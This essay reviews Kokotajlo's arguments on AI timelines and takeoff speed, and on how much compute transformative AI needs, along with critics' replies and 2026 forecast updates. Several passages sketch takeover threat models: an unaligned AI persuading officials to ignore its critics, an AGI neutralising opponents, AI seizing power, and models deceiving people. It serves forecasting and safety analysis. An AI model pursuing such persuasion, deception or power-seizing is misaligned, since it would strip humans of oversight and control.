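Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued against using world economic output as a guide to timelines, because growth might well speed up years after the point of no return, rather than at about the same time or reliably before it. He objected to Christiano's use of doublings and to Ajeya Cotra's definition of TAI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable.

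He also objected to several common arguments about timelines. One was that TAI is very unlikely because growth has slowed over the past century. Another was that TAI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to output. People had also told him that if he gave TAI a 50% chance by 2032, he should give nearly the same chance to 8% annual growth by 2025.

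Finally, he criticized the use of economist David Roodman's growth model to predict TAI. In this model, the growth rate tends to rise as output grows, so each doubling usually takes less time than the last. If doublings took 16 years, then 8, then 4 and so on, infinitely many would fit into 32 years. When the model is fitted to thousands of years of GWP data, its median projection reaches infinity in 2047.

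Kokotajlo had worked out what this implied for TAI in *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* (November 2020), using a ruler on Roodman's graph. On the median path, GWP reached ten times its 2019 level in about 2040. Between 2037 and 2040 it rose a ninth of the way from 1,000 to 1,000,000 on a logarithmic scale, which meant that it grew by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. Cotra's definition implied that the economy would more than double within four years of TAI, so Kokotajlo put the median date for TAI at about 2037. By a rougher extrapolation, he got a 10% chance of TAI by 2027 and 20% by 2030.

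He told readers not to use these dates as a forecast. Growth since 1970 had been slower than the model predicted, and adding recent data kept pushing the predicted infinity later. The model also assumes that more output leads to more people, but since about 1880 fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. Kokotajlo's deeper objection was that faster growth would be an effect of better AI. He compared predicting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperature trends.

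Like faster growth, the point of no return would be an effect of better AI, but it might require different capabilities and follow them after a different delay. Anyone who expected the two to coincide would therefore need to show that both the capabilities and the delays were similar.

Kokotajlo described several reasons why the point of no return might come first. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace a large share of them, but a political faction could afford a brilliant adviser that cost a million dollars a day to run. Transforming the economy also means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, and a war or political campaign can be quicker. An unaligned AI might not even need to win a war if it could persuade people in power to keep ignoring its critics, which Kokotajlo thought could be easy because many respected people would already agree with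 it. He also suggested that rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, that persuasion tools might ruin public debate, or that someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe. Finally, research might advance so quickly that much more dangerous systems arrived before anyone had widely deployed the useful ones.

The more such scenarios there are, the more likely it is that at least one will happen. But a list of ways for the point of no return to come first is weak evidence that it will, because someone could also list ways for growth to come first. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest as a reason to expect the two dates to differ. He thought the point of no return would probably come first, but acknowledged that it could come years after growth.

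### What Christiano and other commenters replied

Kokotajlo used European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thought it was already too late for others to prevent their rise. Yet on Roodman's graph, world output still seemed to be following its old trend, and growth did not really take off until about 1850.

Christiano replied in the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that growth was already very fast by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year. At that rate, it would have grown more than 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but rough estimates put the actual increase at about fiftyfold, or 0.065% a year. He suggested a modern equivalent in which US output doubles in fifteen years and then in seven, and observers recognise the change only at the end. He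 would not find that surprising, so he was not sure that he and Kokotajlo really disagreed.

Kokotajlo replied with figures for world output in which an observer would first have noticed a new trend in 1700. But he conceded that the GDP of the leading countries was a better measure than world output, because growth would presumably speed up there first, though he thought most of his points applied to this measure too. He also concluded that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had thought for a gap between faster growth and the point of no return.

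In another comment, Matthew Barnett supported the essay by citing Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's textbook *The Economics of Growth*, which says that technologies such as steam engines and computers can reduce output at first because businesses have to pay to reorganise around them. If so, weak growth is poor evidence that an important technology has not arrived.

Christiano raised a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that the "point of no return" depends on who is trying to change the outcome. If nobody does anything unusual, the outcome may have been inevitable long before advanced AI. He thought that if people could suddenly summon unprecedented political will, growth would most likely pass 100% a year before it was too late. He did not think any reasonable definition made the point of no return very likely to come before growth had sped up significantly.

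He also gave rough odds for some of Kokotajlo's scenarios: 25% for a fast takeoff, 10% for AI being able to seize power before it could speed up the economy, and 5% for the leading developers hoarding AI. He said he had made up these numbers on the spot.

This objection weakens any claim about dates. Two people can agree on everything that will happen and still disagree on whether it is too late, because they have different ideas of what people could do. Kokotajlo's definition, which refers to people already concerned about AI risk, narrows the range but leaves open how much help they could get from others.

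Christiano also gave examples of how AI products could be much quicker to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy before much better versions existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful, but about a year after the essay he still thought most of the risk came from scenarios where the point of no return came first.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the version of his essay on CLR's website, Kokotajlo answered the objection that AI could be economically useful in many more ways than it could be dangerous. He guessed that AI might have to automate about 30% of human tasks to speed up growth, and that by then it might well be able to do something dangerous. He also agreed with a suggestion that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better measure than gross world product.

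### What Kokotajlo would track instead

Kokotajlo proposed calling a takeoff slow to the extent that it had five features in the period before the first potential point of no return:

- **Warning shots:** smaller alignment failures happen before catastrophic ones.
- **Heterogeneity:** the important AIs differ from one another, and are not all versions of a single model.
- **Risk awareness:** many more people are seriously worried about AI.
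- **Multipolarity:** progress is spread across many projects.
- **Craziness:** many important things are happening quickly, and the world differs from what people had planned for.

A commenter, Ofer, suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds a transformative capability at a time when most influential people think it is very unlikely to be built within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea and considered combining it with warning shots and risk awareness.

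Kokotajlo described two futures to show that these features and GWP could indicate different takeoff speeds. In the first, society has years of warning shots and profitable AI, but new technology takes years to spread, so GWP growth later leaps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. This takeoff is slow by his features but fast by Christiano's definition. In the second, a government suddenly builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so GWP doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is fast by Kokotajlo's features but slow by Christiano's definition.

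The features are closer than output to what matters for safety, but harder to measure. One may suggest a fast takeoff while another suggests a slow one, and people may recognise the end of the period they cover only afterwards. Kokotajlo preferred a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. A later measure by the researcher Tom Davidson is less vague. It is the time AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Davidson estimated this at about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Slow adoption does not affect the measure, because it is based on what AI can do.

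### Growth and AI progress in 2026

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". In a comment, Kokotajlo had defined noticeably faster growth as 9% a year or more. A rise from 3% to 9% growth would add about 6% to output in the first year alone, ten times Furman's larger figure for the whole boom. Furman's estimate is also for the United States, a leading country, and Kokotajlo and Christiano agreed that faster growth should appear first in leading countries.

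AI research may have sped up much more. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks at one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, together with Furman's estimate, it suggests that AI progress can speed up a great deal while GDP barely changes, as Kokotajlo said it could. So it is a mistake to rule out short timelines just because GDP growth is normal.

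The two estimates do not show that a point of no return will come before faster growth. Christiano would expect the same estimates if the economic effects were only a few years behind. But his definition has become harder to reconcile with very short timelines. In 2021 Kokotajlo pointed out that if AGI arrived in 2030 after a slow takeoff, world output should double in 2029, having already doubled between 2025 and 2028. If output grew by about 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would then have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. Kokotajlo thought Christiano and Cotra mostly took the lack of rapid growth as evidence against short timelines, whereas he mostly took it as evidence against a slow takeoff. He put the chance of a fast takeoff, as measured by world output, at about 85%.

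## How much computation would transformative AI need? The 2021 thought experiment

Cotra's 2020 report, known as the biological anchors model, forecast TAI from the computation needed to train it, not from economic growth. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In March 2021 Kokotajlo published *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* to draw attention to what he considered his biggest disagreement with Cotra. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs means a trillion times as much compute.

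### Cotra's model

Cotra first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using only the knowledge of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several biological comparisons to spread her probability over a wide range. The low end was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, which is 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. The high end was the computation performed over the course of evolution. Cotra assumed that our ancestors and their contemporaries together performed about 10^25 FLOP a second, mostly in nervous systems the size of a tiny worm's. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, this comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Estimates for training neural networks of roughly the brain's size fell in between. Kokotajlo measured her graph with a ruler and found that the median of the whole distribution was about 10^35 FLOP.

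She then projected how soon developers could afford such amounts. In Kokotajlo's summary, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, better algorithms would have a similar effect, and higher spending would provide a one-time gain of up to 5 OOMs. Price and algorithms would each contribute 1.2 OOMs a decade, or 3.6 over thirty years, and spending would bring the total to about 12. This is why the model put both the equivalent of +12 OOMs and its median date for TAI at around 2050.

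### Five things to build with a trillion times more

Kokotajlo imagined a "Compute Fairy" who makes computers a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. The deep learning boom still happens, but flagship projects that used about 10^23 FLOP in reality use 10^35 instead. These projects include GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft II. Kokotajlo asked what AI projects could build in this world, and then how likely it was that TAI would appear by the end of 2020. The second question was his way of asking how likely it was that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for TAI with 2020's ideas, and people could answer it without having read Cotra's report.

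Kokotajlo offered five answers to the first question. One was OmegaStar, a version of AlphaStar made ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain. AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses. He estimated that OmegaStar would need at most 10^30 FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft, and roughly 10^34 to practise as much on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam library. It would also learn to predict text, images and video, and talk to billions of people through a chatbot.

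Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model that has 10^17 parameters and learns from the world's text, audio and video. The public writes a library of functions for it, such as splitting a question into parts or checking a fact, and combines them into "bureaucracies" that make plans and carry them out. An evolutionary search then runs 50,000 bureaucracies for 10^8 calls each, reproduces the best and repeats this for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo allowed 6 FLOP per parameter, so each call cost 6 × 10^17 FLOP and the whole search cost

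10^8 × 50,000 × 50,000 × 6 × 10^17 = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP.

A reader pointed out that running a model, as opposed to training it, takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Kokotajlo accepted this correction, which reduces the total to 5 × 10^34 FLOP. The reader also noted that the calculation assumes one token per call, though a call can use many more. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP, 500 times the budget. Cutting both the population and the number of generations from 50,000 to about 2,200 would bring it back to 10^35, but nobody knows whether either number would be enough.

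Crystal Nights, named after a short story, is a hypothetical project to evolve intelligent creatures in a virtual world. Kokotajlo took Cotra's estimate for evolution as 10^41 FLOP, so the project would have to use a millionth of that compute. He thought starting with large-brained land animals might reduce the compute by a factor of ten or a hundred. For the rest, he relied on measures such as reducing the food big brains need, raising the mutation rate and rewarding creatures for solving puzzles. He compared this to dog breeding, which is much faster than natural evolution, but did not estimate the speedup. At least four of the six orders of magnitude therefore rest on the analogy.

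In Skunkworks, engineers run simulations with a million times more computation and use an evolutionary search to try 1,000 variations of each design for 1,000 generations. A similar search had already designed antennas for a NASA spacecraft. Two of those antennas together were 93% efficient, compared with 38% for two conventional ones. Kokotajlo suggested that Skunkworks might quickly produce some of the technologies on his 2020 list of changes before AGI, though he wasn't sure it would be a big deal. A reader who worked in aerospace objected that engineers often lack good experimental data, for instance on how fuel sloshes in zero gravity, and Kokotajlo largely agreed.

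Neuromorph simulates a scanned human brain, filling in whatever the scan misses with random but biologically plausible detail. Simulating a neuron fairly realistically takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, so a brain takes about 10^17 FLOP per second, and Kokotajlo allowed 10^25 FLOP for a simulated year. The project could run 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each to search for settings that produce something intelligent.

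### What the answer does to timelines

Kokotajlo answered the second question with 90%. He would have said 99% on his inside view alone, but he called this "obviously overconfident" and lowered it to allow for unknown problems and other people's judgment. He gave much the same answer for the AI-induced point of no return. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%.

In a footnote he worked out what happens if someone accepts the rest of Cotra's model but raises the share of probability below 10^35 FLOP from 50% to 80%. He multiplied the probabilities below that amount by 80/50, or 1.6, so the old 30% mark became the 48% mark, roughly the new median. In Cotra's spreadsheet the 30% mark fell just after 2040 and the median just after 2050, so the new median is about ten years earlier. Other changes mattered less. For example, assuming that chips would keep improving at their historical rate moved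 her median only to about 2045.

Raising the answer from 80% to 90% changes little under this method, because the new median moves only from the 31% mark of the old distribution to the 28% mark. The shape of the distribution matters more. Scaling makes the probability drop suddenly at 10^35, to a quarter of its level just below. Someone who thinks 10^35 would very likely be enough should think 10^34 nearly as likely to be enough, and smoothing the curve to reflect this moves the date earlier. Kokotajlo therefore considered 2040 a conservative estimate for someone who answered 80%.

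Part of his confidence came from an argument in "Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI" (January 2021). People often expected TAI to be very difficult because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. Kokotajlo replied that evolution tends to produce such designs even when simple ones would work. Birds are intricate and efficient too, but once engines were powerful enough for their weight, engineers built aeroplanes without understanding how to build a bird. The brain would therefore look just as complicated even if TAI required only a large, simple neural network.

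This weakens one argument for long timelines, but it does not show that a simple design exists or that 10^35 FLOP would find it. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, accepted the point about birds but still thought +12 OOMs might be too little. He argued that people don't usually design much better artefacts than evolution does, and that reproducing one as resource-intensive as the brain might take more compute than that.

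### Objections and replies

One reviewer liked the question but complained that the essay describes what goes into the five projects and leaves readers to imagine what would come out. Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to the claim that more computation would be useful for engineering simulations. Kokotajlo admitted that he had left out most of the argument, partly for lack of time and partly because he was uneasy about publishing convincing designs for AGI, which was also why he chose +12 OOMs over +6. He would have argued from scaling laws, the regular improvement of neural networks as they get more parameters, data and computation. He thought OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would be able to plan, deceive people and speed up AI research. The complaint is still fair, because the 90% figure depends on showing that greater size would produce such abilities, and the essay mostly leaves that argument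 out.

Shah tested Neuromorph on a much smaller animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating them for a day, for 100 generations of 100 worms, takes

302 × 86,400 × 1.2 million × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP,

which he priced at about $3. So if the method works, why had nobody produced a convincing simulated worm? Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, since their genes can specify every neuron individually, whereas human genes cannot. Shah said that even if worms were 100 times harder, the cost would still be only $300. He expected the human version to produce gibberish, because so many details, such as how neurons connect, would be left to the search. Neither of them had studied the research on worms. Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least promising of the five but still gave it more than a 50% chance.

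Adam Shimi and colleagues argued in their *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* that the essay could shorten timelines only if +12 OOMs were available soon. Kokotajlo said he didn't expect anything like that much compute soon. He argued that if +12 OOMs would very likely be enough, the probability previously assigned to larger amounts has to move to smaller ones, and some of it should go to +6 or less. He compared this to guessing how much steel a local bridge will need. Learning how much the world's longest bridge used rules out the highest guesses and makes all the lower ones more likely.

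Another critic replied with a game of two coin tosses. A player scores 1 if the first coin is heads, 2 if it is tails and the second is heads, and 3 if both are tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin is heads rules out a score of 3, but the chance of scoring 1 stays at 50%, while the chance of scoring 2 rises to 50%. Similarly, someone might think that +4 OOMs will be enough only if some surprising effect appears, and nothing in the essay makes such an effect more likely.

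Kokotajlo conceded that the right update depends on what a person already believes, but he also had a better argument. Anyone who puts 80% on +12 OOMs being enough and under 20% on +6 must put more than 60% on the six OOMs in between, and only 20% on everything above +12. That requires surprising confidence about exactly how much computation TAI needs. This is a good reason to take +6 seriously, but only for people who already put something like 80% on +12.

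Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, put 65% on +12 OOMs and 25% on +6, a much flatter distribution, and Kokotajlo agreed that these numbers were consistent. Carlsmith also asked whether the same reasoning would have misled people in earlier decades. Kokotajlo thought it would not have, because in 2010 nobody had scaling laws to extrapolate and training computation was growing by only one or two OOMs a decade. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance of AI with dangerous planning abilities by 2030, and Kokotajlo gave 50%. Kokotajlo later entered +10 OOMs, his guess at Carlsmith's median, into a takeoff model, which gave 2033 as the median date for a singularity.

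In the essay, Kokotajlo could think of only one way he might be wrong, which was that TAI might need some special mental structure that even Crystal Nights couldn't find. To his surprise, early respondents to his poll agreed with him, but he later met people whose answers were below 80%, and he came up with more reasons he might be wrong. Scaling laws might break down, as they arguably had for an older kind of language model. He gave this a 20% chance of happening within the next 6 OOMs, in which case Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail and OmegaStar might too. He had also heard that very large versions of AlphaStar might be hard to train.

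The researcher Abram Demski asked how quickly computation would grow. +12 OOMs would take about 75 years if computation for the largest projects went back to growing by one OOM every six or seven years, but about twelve years at the much faster rate of the 2010s. Kokotajlo answered that the thought experiment concerned only how much computation TAI needs, and that he would add the pace of growth separately. He did claim that TAI would come by 2030 if +6 OOMs were enough with 2020's ideas, and probably even if it took +8.

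### Training runs since 2020

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is an increase of 3.2 OOMs in five years, four times what Demski's slower rate would have given. Leading developers rarely publish these figures, so the largest runs of 2026 are harder to estimate. Epoch AI found that training computation at the frontier had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, 4.2 OOMs more than GPT-3.

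Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. At her rate, a given amount of computation would become about 32% more effective each year. In a retrospective that a commenter quoted under AI Futures Project's grading of AI 2027, the writer Scott Alexander put the real figure at 200% a year, though he found that she was close on spending and price. A 200% gain each year triples effectiveness annually, which adds 2.9 OOMs over six years. Together with larger training runs, this is equivalent to roughly +7 OOMs.

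The pace has therefore been about as fast as Kokotajlo's claim required. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or +5.8 OOMs, would probably be feasible by 2030, not counting better algorithms. But these figures support only the part of the claim about pace. Taken at face value, the +7 counts somewhat against +6 being enough, since AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. But AI may already be capable enough, with the change still to come.

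The +7 is a crude conversion, though. Algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much less computation a new method needs to match an old result. That doesn't show what GPT-3's methods would do with a million times more computation, which nobody has tried. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and software that lets models act as agents. GPT-3 mostly relied on the first. If a run of 10^28 FLOP produces TAI in 2027, that will show that 10^28 was enough with 2027's ideas. Someone who thought 2020's ideas needed 10^38 could still be right about that, and wrong only about how fast ideas would improve.

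Mathematics is a good example. Carlsmith had cited DeepMind's finding in 2021 that larger language models gained little in mathematics and logical reasoning. Models have since become very good at both, but developers used reinforcement learning as well as scale, so the improvement doesn't show that scale alone would have been enough. But some of the newer methods resemble Kokotajlo's projects. Amp(GPT-7) was a language model that called itself and other tools to carry out plans, much like current AI agents, and OmegaStar combined text prediction with reinforcement learning. The success of these combinations is some evidence that he was right about what people could do with ideas that already existed in 2020.

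### How Cotra and Kokotajlo changed their timelines

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. In her forecasts for 2026, she gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research and a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the top human experts.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When he adjusted all the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet, he got a median of about 2030. He now forecasts narrower milestones, such as an Automated Coder, an AI good enough at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. By January 2026 his median for this milestone had drifted to late 2029, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. In April he moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

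*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers; these forecasts no longer start from brains or evolution. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain beyond normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. That takes about 21 months from August 2026, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

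By November he expected faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. They calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount reached five months later in the AI 2027 scenario. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. He and his co-authors now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.
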